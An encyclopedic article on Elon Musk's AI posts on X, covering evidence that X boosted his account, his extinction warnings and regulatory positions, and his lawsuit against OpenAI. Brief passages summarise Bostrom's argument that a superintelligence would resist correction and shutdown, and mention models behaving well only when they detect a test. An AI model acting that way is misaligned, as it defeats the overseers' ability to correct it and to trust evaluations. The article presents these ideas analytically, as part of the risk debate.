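# Elon Musk's posts about AI on X (@elonmusk)

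## The account, its owner and its reach

@elonmusk is the personal account of Elon Musk on X, the social network called Twitter until July 2023. Musk runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later sued it. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI, whose language models and chatbot are called Grok. He has posted about artificial intelligence since at least 2014. He has also owned X since October 2022, so he controls the software that determines how many people see his posts.

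### Owners, names and terms

Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 for $44 billion. On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X Corp., which operates the platform, for $33 billion. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 for $250 billion and listed on the stock market the same year. Musk controlled both buyer and seller in the last two deals, so neither price shows what an outsider would have paid. As a result of these deals, Musk's praise of Grok, which promoted a private start-up in 2023, now promotes a listed company's product to an audience that includes its shareholders.

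The AI business has changed owners and names. It was called xAI for most of the time Musk has posted about it. It became SpaceXAI on 6 July 2026, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after a White House order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He set no date for the change.

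A few terms recur in the posts. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Musk has also used it for a machine smarter than the smartest human, which is a higher bar, so whether a forecast came true can depend on the definition. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The singularity is the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer events, though people who use the term rarely say how anyone would recognise it. p(doom) is a person's estimate, normally a judgement rather than a calculation, of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

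### Followers and views

The account had more than 80 million followers in April 2022, when Musk offered to buy Twitter. By February 2023 it had nearly 129 million, according to *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, an investigation by the technology newsletter Platformer. Graham and Andrejevic (2024), two Australian media researchers, put the figure at more than 200 million in the autumn of 2024. These figures include dormant and automated accounts, and a follower may not see a given post.

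Since December 2022 each post has also shown a public count of views, or impressions, which is the number of times the post appeared on a screen. The count includes people who scrolled past without reading, and one person can add to it more than once. Platformer saw good reasons to doubt that the numbers were accurate even as a count of appearances. One joke in February 2023 drew a reported 118.4 million impressions and the next post 49.9 million, while some posts from earlier that month had stayed below 8 million. The number of followers cannot have changed much in two weeks, but the content of the posts and the ranking software did change.

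There is some evidence that the feed as a whole can persuade users. In a field experiment published in *Nature*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) changed the feed settings of real users and found that the ranked feed moved users' political views to the right. The experiment ran in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement, as T-invariant's *Social Networks* recounts. It measured the effect of the whole feed on political views. Nobody has shown a similar effect for Musk's posts on AI, and a post with 50 million views may have changed very few minds.

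### Did the platform favour the account?

The best evidence that the platform boosted Musk's posts comes from a few days in February 2023. On the night of the Super Bowl, Musk and President Joe Biden both posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles. Biden's post drew nearly 29 million impressions. Musk's drew just over 9.1 million, and he deleted it. According to Platformer, which cited documents and people familiar with the events, he flew back to the Bay Area that night to demand an explanation, and his deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem. Roughly 80 people worked on it. By Monday afternoon they had deployed code that let his posts skip the feed's quality filters, multiplied their score by 1,000 and exempted his account from the rules that stop a single author from flooding a feed. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", but it applied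 only to Musk. The factor was later reduced, but some of the boost remained.

According to the same report, some engineers thought that there was a real fault and that Musk's posts were appearing only about half as often as the system's logic implied. Others pointed to the large number of people who had blocked or muted him. Fortune (2023) reported that week that Musk called the article "bogus" and said he was going after the "disgruntled employee" he believed was its source.

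Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 US users between 11 and 27 February. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that the ranking algorithm would have shown and, at the same time, the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Musk's posts appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked ones, a gain of 1,236. The next largest gain for any account was 144. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the data with a sample balanced between left and right, and counted people instead of posts. Musk reached 94 of 376 users in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked feed.

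A ranking system that rewards engagement will lift any famous and provocative author, so some of this gain would have occurred without special code. The team also began collecting data only the day before the Super Bowl, so it had no more than two or three days of feeds from before the change for comparison. Still, fame alone does not easily explain the gap between Musk and everyone else, since the president's account, second in the ranked feeds, appeared only 295 times. Milli and colleagues noted Musk's denial and still called the amplification abnormally high. *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) reported similar evidence from data that a Queensland University of Technology researcher collected through Twitter's own interface. Together with the detail in Platformer's account, this evidence makes a deliberate boost in February 2023 very likely,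 though how long it lasted is unknown.

The evidence for a second boost, in July 2024, is weaker. Graham and Andrejevic compared engagement with Musk's posts to that of prominent political accounts from 1 January to 25 October 2024. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) describes their method. They first kept a running total of how far each measure departed from its average, and found that the trend in this total changed sharply around 13 July. They then subtracted the change in the comparison accounts from the change in Musk's to estimate the change particular to him. Before the break, his posts averaged about 4.43 million more views than the others. After it, they gained roughly another 6.4 million beyond the general rise.

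| Change after mid-July 2024 | Musk | Comparison accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |

The date makes the cause hard to establish. On 13 July a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally, and Musk endorsed Trump the same day. Either event could have drawn people to Musk's posts without any change to the code. Subtracting the rise seen in the comparison accounts corrects fairly well for the shooting, which drew attention to everyone who posts about American politics. It cannot correct for the endorsement, because the world's richest man had just become a leading figure in a presidential campaign and no account in the comparison group went through anything similar.

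The group was also small and uneven. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, a blog post on the working paper, notes that the paper used only ten accounts, with politicians on the Democratic side and commentators plus Donald Trump Jr. on the Republican side. It also notes that the paper never mentions the shooting.

Musk's retweets rose faster than his views, so each view produced about 40 per cent more retweets than before. A ranking boost shows posts to more people but doesn't give them more reason to share, so at least part of the jump in retweets must have come from excited readers. But retweets per view rose by about 60 per cent for the comparison accounts. Musk's views grew more than theirs while his retweets per view grew less, as one would expect if the platform had also pushed his posts to people who cared less about them. The averages are too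 coarse to settle the question, and the researchers say it is impossible to know without access to the company's systems.

Later work has mostly measured the feed's political slant. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, each operated by a language model with a fixed persona. They found more toxic and right-leaning content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but did not single out Musk's account. A *New York Times* analysis, summarised by FlowingData (2025), is more relevant here, though its evidence is thinner. It found that three users with large audiences lost much of their reach after quarrelling with Musk. The timing suggests a connection, but the cause is unproven.

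When Musk released X's code on 31 March 2023, he posted that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Readers soon found a label in it called "author_is_elon", next to labels for Democrats and Republicans. The software executive Anil Dash told Fortune (2023) that the explanation was probably boring. A label of this kind only identifies a post, so its presence doesn't establish whether any score depended on it.

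The most thorough reading of X's public code so far is *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traces the September 2025 version backwards from the finished feed to its inputs. It describes no rule specific to Musk, but it finds 13 places where the running code depends on something X has withheld, including the models that score each post and the real values of 30 ranking weights, which the public code sets to zero. Any of these withheld parts could favor one account without the public code showing it.

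The January 2026 rewrite is even harder to inspect. It uses a model adapted from Grok to rank posts, and PPC Land (2026) reports that it drops almost all hand-written rules and omits the trained model and the weights. It includes a step that lowers the score of an author who appears repeatedly in one feed, which is roughly the safeguard that engineers had switched off for Musk in 2023. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argues that any bias is now in what the model has learned, so nobody can find it by reading the code. The code is therefore not enough to establish whether the company biases the ranking, and high view counts on Musk's AI posts since early 2023 are poor evidence of public interest in what he wrote.

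### Reading the posts as evidence

Many of Musk's statements about AI are replies of a few words that can only be understood alongside the post he was answering. For example, when a user asked whether SpaceXAI could become SpaceXSI, he replied, "Yes, we will make that change". Read with the question, this is a statement of intent to rename his AI company. It was reported in headlines as a plan, and the company's account was still using the old name when Constantin wrote. Musk's agreement with someone else's long post is harder to interpret, since a "yes" or "true" may apply to the whole argument or only its last line.

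In the February 2023 data, Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts Musk had replied to or retweeted gained more from the ranked feed than otherwise similar accounts, by an average of 1.5 extra users out of 376. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a one-word reply to a claim about AI can help spread the claim without committing Musk to much.

Musk's jokes are also easy to misread. The day after the engineers changed the ranking, he posted a meme in which a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeds a bottle to another labelled "Twitter". To Graham and Andrejevic, the meme seemed to confirm the boost, but it can also be read as mocking a rumour. Within days, Musk was calling the report of the boost bogus.

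Posts that make promises are easier to use because readers can check them. The code released in March 2023 came with a statement that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and that the public version would reflect substantial improvements. Bekavac and Mayer counted two substantive updates to that public version over the next two and a half years. In January 2026 Musk promised to release the new code, including the code for advertising, within seven days. It arrived after ten days, and PPC Land found nothing in it about how X ranks advertisements.

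Some quotations shared as Musk's posts never appeared on the account in that form. The remark that with AI "we are summoning the demon" comes from a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, and others come from podcasts, conferences and court. Musk also deletes posts, as he did after the Super Bowl, and a news report may then be the only record. A quotation is most reliable when it comes with a date, an outlet that saw the original and, for a reply, the post it answered.

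## Warnings of extinction and calls for regulation

Musk's warnings about AI on the account go back to 3 August 2014, when he had about a million followers, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. He posted twice on the subject that day, and *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) gives both posts in full. In one, Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The book was not due out in the United States until 1 September, according to *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014). In the other post, Musk wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was "increasingly probable".

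### Bostrom's argument and the boot loader

According to Digital Trends' summary of his book, Bostrom argues that machine intelligence could overtake human intelligence and become the dominant force on Earth. He sees a danger because intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a machine could plan brilliantly in pursuit of something that people find worthless or harmful. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off, so the machine would have a reason to resist correction. If it also improved itself quickly, people might get only one chance to give it the right goals.

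This argument explains Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. A warhead does nothing until someone fires it, whereas a superintelligence would act on plans of its own. Every step of the argument is disputed, though, and Musk wrote only that AI was "potentially" more dangerous. He did not mention the possible benefits. The Independent's *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than nukes'* notes that an obedient or ethical superintelligence could speed up human progress enormously.

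A boot loader is the small program that runs first when a computer starts. It loads the operating system, hands over control and then has nothing more to do. In Musk's metaphor, humanity is the boot loader and superintelligence is the operating system. The metaphor implies that people will lose control, but not necessarily that they will die, since a boot loader normally stays on the disk.

In October 2026 Musk returned to the boot loader metaphor, which he had used in 2014 for an outcome he hoped to avoid. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he now suggested that serving as the boot loader could count as success for humanity if superintelligence then spread beyond Earth, though he still had concerns about safety. Sending superintelligence into space would require many rockets, and by 2026 Musk ran a listed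 company that made both rockets and AI.

### Calls for governments to act

Musk called for an international regulatory framework for AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, according to Kedmey (2014) in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reports that he wanted governments to begin regulating AI development and said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" next to what was possible.

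Musk's best-known posts on regulation came in August 2017, while North Korea was threatening a missile strike on Guam. He told followers they should be concerned about AI safety, which he said carried "vastly more risk than North Korea", and attached a picture with the words "In the end the machines will win." In a second post he listed cars, planes, food and drugs as dangers to the public that governments already regulate, and added, "AI should be too." Segarra (2017), in *Elon Musk*, dates the first post to Friday 11 August, but the embedded copies of both posts are dated 12 August, presumably because of time zones.

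The comparison with North Korea is hard to assess because Musk didn't say what period it covered. A missile strike was a danger that month, while the AI systems of 2017 could not have threatened humanity, so the claim only makes sense about the long run. Musk gives more of an argument in the second post, and a moderate one, since he asks only that AI be regulated like other hazardous products. He doesn't say what a regulator would test or who would do the testing. Regulators of cars and drugs have also learned a great deal from past accidents, which would be impossible after an extinction.

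In March 2023 Musk supported a much more drastic measure by signing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading lab paused. Musk had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter came out, and he announced the company that July.

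The timing raised suspicion that Musk wanted his competitors to wait while he caught up. A six-month pause would have barely affected xAI, which had no model near the level of GPT-4. But he had been asking for outside control of AI for more than eight years and might well have signed even without an AI company of his own, so the letter is weak evidence of his motives either way.

His support for a Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024 is better evidence, because by then his own company, xAI, was building on a scale that the bill would probably have covered. The bill applied to developers who spent more than $100 million on a model or passed a computing-power threshold. According to Quartz, they would have had to add safeguards, test for safety and be able to shut a model down at any time. The state attorney general could have taken action against developers whose models caused "severe harm".

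On 26 August 2024, Musk posted that it was a "tough call" but that "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". OpenAI, the investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, supported it (Fortune, 2024). The State Assembly passed it that week despite opposition from prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

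In the same post, Musk wrote that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. The calls described here go back only to October 2014, about half that long.

### The 2026 proposal: competitors as inspectors

By July 2026 Musk had a different remedy, which was for leading developers to review one another's models before release. He proposed it in an interview with *The Economist*, where he also said that humans were unlikely to stay in control of AI within a decade. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the scheme, which Musk wanted to start "immediately", in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. The companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and each would give the others a week or two of early access to a new model. The government would step in only if a company had flagged a problem and the developer was not working to fix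 it.

He argued that officials who are not building frontier models would find it difficult to know whether one was safe to release. This is a serious point because few people outside the labs have the skill and computing power to test such systems well. Competitors have both, along with a motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate those faults or use early access to copy what they see. Every company in the scheme would also want its own next model approved quickly, which could make all of them lenient. A week may be long enough to find a security flaw but too short to discover that a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test.

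Musk gave more detail by video at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, on 14 September. (Some reports say the 15th, but TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026) was online by the early hours of the 15th, Los Angeles time.) He called China's participation indispensable, according to 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺* (2026). He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers, and said they should stop marking their own homework, as the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 reported in *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). He raised the idea shortly before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, but Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, reported that a sweeping AI deal there was unlikely.

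The proposal is very different from Musk's 2017 posts. Carmakers and drug companies don't approve one another's products. In 2024 Musk also accepted a bill that gave a state attorney general power over developers, but in 2026 he wanted the government involved only as a last resort. He may have concluded that legislation is too slow for the technology, since he told *The Economist* that even six months would be a long delay.

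On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers to improve their models more slowly, and Musk posted, "Dario is right." Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, and others took this as support for a slowdown. 澎湃新闻 reported that Musk later explained that he agreed about the seriousness of the risk but was not endorsing Amodei's whole plan. The plan included government regulation and independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting such evaluators, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

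### How likely he thinks catastrophe is

Musk gave his best-known estimates of p(doom) in spoken remarks. Only one figure here comes from a post, in which he agreed with a number already under discussion.

| Date | Where | Estimate | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | About 10–20% that AI ends humanity | Spoken |
| October 2024 | Future Investment Initiative, Riyadh | 10–20% that AI "goes bad" | Spoken |
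| February 2025 | *The Joe Rogan Experience* | 20% chance of annihilation | Spoken |
| September 2026 | X | Roughly 10% chance of extinction | Posted, in agreement |

The figures don't show a trend, and "goes bad" could cover disasters that leave most people alive.

The September 2026 post followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the company of gambling with people's lives. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next ten years above 10 per cent. Musk at first suggested that Coxon's announcement was a "psy op". Legum (2026) wrote in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that Musk later "more or less" agreed with odds of one in ten. His agreement with someone else's estimate is weaker evidence of his views than the numbers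 he chose himself.

Days later, at the All-In Summit, Musk said, "The danger of AI is very significant at this point." He also mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for warning that their technology had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity while offering investors shares. Musk had just accepted roughly the same odds himself, and his company SpaceX also went public that year.

He has become more flippant about the subject, although the estimates have stayed high. At the same summit he joked that we are all going to die anyway, which TRT Haber used as its headline. On 19 October he posted that many people might be "one-shotted" by "super persuasive super intelligences" and added, "I might be one of them." The term comes from video games, where it means killed by a single hit. Online, it also describes someone whose mind has been permanently changed by a single experience. EconoTimes' *Elon Musk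 Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) notes that Musk neither defined the word nor gave an example.

It is also unclear which machines he meant. *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reported that two weeks before this post he had adopted the White House's term and posted "No more AI", so "super intelligences" may simply mean AI systems, including chatbots that people already use. If he meant the word in Bostrom's sense, the post was about the future. The danger in either case is persuasion, because a sufficiently persuasive machine could get people to hand over control without needing weapons.

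### Why build something he fears?

Musk's fullest answer in 2026 came in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October. Isaacson asked how he had gone from calling for a pause to building large models himself. According to the Chinese version published by 虎嗅网 as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk replied that the threat to human survival remained and that he had never denied it. His case for taking part runs as follows:

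1. Competition to build advanced AI is worldwide, and no individual can stop it.
2. Someone will therefore build it whether or not Musk does.
3. A spectator has no influence on the result, while a developer may be able to correct the technology's course.
4. It is therefore better to take part.

The conclusion also depends on two premises: that Musk's influence makes AI safer than it would otherwise be, and that this benefit outweighs any harm he does by joining. For the first, he relies on his claim that an AI trained to seek truth will be safe.

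One objection to the second is that another well-funded developer speeds up the race, because his competitors have to release models sooner to stay ahead and have less time for testing. Musk replies that the race would continue without him. That is probably true, but one more competitor can still make it faster. Legum notes that SpaceX also sells computing capacity to Anthropic, so Musk is helping a competitor build AI.

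The first step of the argument, that nobody can stop AI development alone, also leaves out collective action. The pause letter was an attempt to stop it together, and in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both said publicly that they wanted a slower pace. If coordination is possible, joining the race and watching it are not the only options.

Musk gave a harsher warning in August 2026 to employees of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. According to The Information, he told them that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that his company therefore had to build it before others did. Landymore (2026) asks in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* why it should matter who builds it first if nobody can control it.

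The builders of a system that nobody can control may still shape its goals before they lose control. Musk told Isaacson that a superintelligence might treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. On this view, what matters most is which developer will build a system whose goals include keeping such a reserve. Landymore points out that Musk did not argue, as competitors such as Anthropic do, that his company was the one to trust with this. Without that claim, there is no safety argument for his company to be first.

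Musk also worried in the interview that a superintelligence trained on many stories of machines destroying humanity might absorb the hostility in them. If he is right, his own posts warning about AI since 2014 would add to that risk.

### What xAI did about regulation

xAI has accepted some rules on extreme risks. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework, a document in which a developer explains what dangers it will test for and how it will respond to them. It promised an updated version within three months, missed that date and published one in August. In July it agreed to sign part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with EU law. xAI accepted the chapter on safety and security and rejected those on transparency and copyright, arguing that other parts of the code would harm innovation.

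xAI has challenged other kinds of rules in court. At the end of 2025 it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In September 2026 it asked a federal court to block a Minnesota law against using AI to make nude images of people without their consent, after a lower court refused. Legum reports that xAI was also facing numerous lawsuits over sexually explicit images of real people, including children, that users had made with Grok.

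These choices are consistent if Musk wants regulation only for catastrophic risks, since neither lawsuit concerns extinction. But in 2017 he argued more broadly, comparing AI with food and cars, which governments regulate mostly because of ordinary injuries. Sexual images of real children are also a danger to the public by ordinary standards.

His peer-review proposal doesn't depend on a court or a legislature. Competitors already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They don't show one another unreleased models, however. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that xAI was not a member when Musk called for closer cooperation in July 2026.

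## Posts about OpenAI and the lawsuit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Musk among its founders. By the spring of 2026 it was a business worth more than $850 billion, and Musk was in court trying to undo the change. He had been complaining about it on X for six years, and the defense lawyers used one of those posts against him.

### What the founders wanted

Musk founded the lab with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Greg Brockman, now its president, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others, partly as a counterweight to Google. Even then, he had doubts about its legal form. On 20 November 2015 he wrote to Altman that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). OpenAI (2024) published the email in a timeline of the dispute.

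Sources disagree about how much Musk gave OpenAI. In March 2023 he posted that he had donated about $100 million (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI (2024) put the figure at less than $45 million in its first reply to his lawsuit, and by the time of the trial Musk's own figure was about $38 million. Brown reported $1 billion in *OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk says secretive A.I. firm 'should be more open'*, but that was a pledge. Musk had suggested announcing that sum and had offered to cover whatever other donors did not.

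In 2017 the founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, far more than they expected to raise in donations. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes from a call that September in which Musk said they had to work out how to move from a nonprofit to a "B-corp or C-corp or something" that was still essentially philanthropic. He added that the nonprofit should continue in some form. A B-corp, or public benefit corporation, can make profits but also has a stated public purpose. Musk registered one for OpenAI the same month.

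The talks failed over control. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, his liaison with the lab, wrote at the time that he was fairly immovable on a stake of 50 to 60 per cent. After the others refused, he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and they refused that too. He left the board in February 2018.

A year later, Musk gave his reasons for leaving in posts that Bloomberg News' *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX* (2019) reported on 17 February. He said he had to concentrate on engineering and manufacturing problems at his other companies. Business Insider also quotes him as saying that Tesla was competing with OpenAI for staff and that he "didn't agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do". OpenAI says he told colleagues that their chance of success was zero and that he would build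 an AGI competitor inside Tesla. Both accounts include a conflict with Tesla, but Musk's posts leave out his failed bid for control. Messages from 2017 support OpenAI on that point.

Other documents are more awkward for OpenAI. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end", because the others still hoped to create a for-profit. He also wrote that converting the lab without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that Brockman was considering Musk's demand that he and Sutskever commit to the nonprofit, and that they never made that commitment. This is a better defense against the charge that they lied to Musk than against the charge that they hid their intentions from him. Musk's lawyers also quoted selectively, citing his words about a "philanthropic endeavor" from the September call but leaving out the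 part about a B-corp or C-corp.

### The complaint takes shape

Musk remained friendly in public for a while, congratulating OpenAI in August 2018 when its software won a video-game match. But in February 2020, after *MIT Technology Review* published a critical article about the lab, he posted that OpenAI "should be more open". He also replied to a user who had asked seven months earlier whether the nonprofit was quietly turning into a for-profit. "Unfortunately, I must agree that these are reasonable concerns," Musk wrote. By then OpenAI had set up a commercial arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion.

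Musk next complained after Microsoft bought an exclusive licence for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. On 24 September 2020 he called the deal "the opposite of open" and wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" (CNN, 2020).

Musk posted the fullest version on 17 February 2023, a few weeks after Microsoft had announced another multibillion-dollar investment. Hetzner (2023) quotes the whole post in *Elon Musk lashes out at the ChatGPT sensation he helped create*. Musk said he had named the company "Open" AI because it was meant to be an open-source nonprofit, and that it was now a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". He added, "Not what I intended at all." Eight days earlier, Altman had asked Zilis whether he should praise Musk publicly on X, and he later did.

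Musk's complaint that OpenAI had become closed was accurate. When the company released GPT-4 that March, outside researchers also criticised how little it disclosed. But Musk had accepted in private that this would happen. He answered "Yup" when Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

Musk exaggerated when he described OpenAI as "controlled by Microsoft". Microsoft eventually invested more than $13 billion, and its executives gave their views on who should sit on OpenAI's board during the crisis of November 2023. But the board had removed Altman as chief executive (he returned within days), which it could hardly have done if Microsoft had been in charge.

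### Insults and a takeover bid

Musk sued OpenAI at the end of February 2024. The next week, after the company published its first reply with a selection of his emails, he posted that he would drop the case if it changed its name to ClosedAI.

On 10 February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Altman declined on X and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. Musk replied, "Swindler". Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped its conversion and preserved the charity's mission, so he may have bid partly to make the conversion more expensive. OpenAI's board rejected the bid.

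OpenAI countersued in April 2025, alleging that Musk was trying to slow it down for his own benefit. It called his bid a sham and said his tactics included broadcasting attacks to his followers on X, which he controlled. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI described the public attacks and the lawsuits as a single campaign of harassment to help xAI. By then, Musk was calling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "Scam Altman".

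### From the first filing to the trial

Musk filed his first suit in a California state court on 29 February 2024, arguing that OpenAI had broken its founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety. He dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. In November he added Microsoft as a defendant and asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's conversion while the case continued. She called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch. In May 2025 she dismissed the claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but let the fraud and unjust enrichment claims proceed.

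In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees supported Musk's suit, telling the court that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots. California's attorney general declined to join the suit that month. In October OpenAI completed its restructuring as a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit receiving a 26 per cent stake and Microsoft 27 per cent. Musk now had to ask the court to reverse the conversion.

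Three claims went to trial, according to the technology news site GeekWire, and fraud was no longer among them. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. To prove the first claim, he had to show that his exchanges with the other founders had created a trust, legally binding them to use his money for an agreed charitable purpose, and that they had violated that trust. OpenAI's lawyers said his donations had no conditions attached.

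Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their roles. He also sought up to $134 billion or $150 billion in damages, depending on the report, and asked in April 2026 that any damages go to OpenAI's charity. That request removed one financial motive for suing, but he would still have benefited greatly from weakening a competitor. Daily Journal's *Musk's motives fair game in upcoming OpenAI trial, judge says* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers would let OpenAI's lawyers question him about his financial incentive to sue.

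### Three weeks in Oakland

Jury selection took place on 27 April 2026. Musk did not attend but spent part of the morning attacking Altman and Brockman on X, according to Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Jurors 'Rose Up to the Plate,' Judge Seats Nine*. The next day, before opening statements, OpenAI's lawyers complained about posts in which Musk had called Altman "Scam Altman" and accused him of stealing a charity.

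Gonzalez Rogers asked both sides to control their "propensity to use social media to make things worse outside this courtroom" (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs*, 2026). Musk said he was only answering OpenAI's posts. Washington Examiner's *Judge excoriates Musk for posting about OpenAI case and threatens gag order* (2026) said she threatened a gag order, but a Reuters report carried by CTV News said she was reluctant to issue one. Musk, Altman and Brockman all agreed to post less.

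When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, she also told him that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. This made legal sense, since jurors could decide whether the founders had misused a charity without deciding whether AI might kill everyone, but it meant the trial could not test Musk's original accusation that OpenAI had sacrificed safety.

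Musk testified from 28 to 30 April. On the last day, a lawyer asked whether xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI's models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Musk called this a general practice among AI companies. When pressed on whether that meant yes, he answered, "Partly", and added that using other companies' models to check one's own was standard. His answer shows that xAI had benefited from the work of a company whose secrecy he had been attacking for years. It establishes very little about Grok's quality, because he didn't say how much of Grok's training had relied on OpenAI's models.

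One of Musk's main exhibits was a March 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Scott doubted that donors had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk later made much the same complaint in public. Scott testified that he had been thinking of another donor, Reid Hoffman, and had written as a sceptic assessing a deal.

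### The post of September 2020

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The American Bazaar gives the date before which any harm was too old for each claim:

| Claim | Defendants | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 5 August 2022 |
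| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | 14 November 2021 |

Most reports mentioned a three-year limit, but the cutoff date for unjust enrichment is only two years before the federal filing. The cutoff date for Microsoft is later than the first cutoff date because Musk sued Microsoft later.

His post about Microsoft's "capture" of OpenAI is older than all three dates. GeekWire reports that it was key to the defence's argument on both days of closing statements. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, told jurors it proved that, years before he sued, Musk had believed OpenAI had broken its alleged promises to him. "We just ask you to remember one thing, the tweet," he said. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had testified that Musk never raised such concerns with him, so the public post was better evidence of what Musk believed than anything he had said to Nadella.

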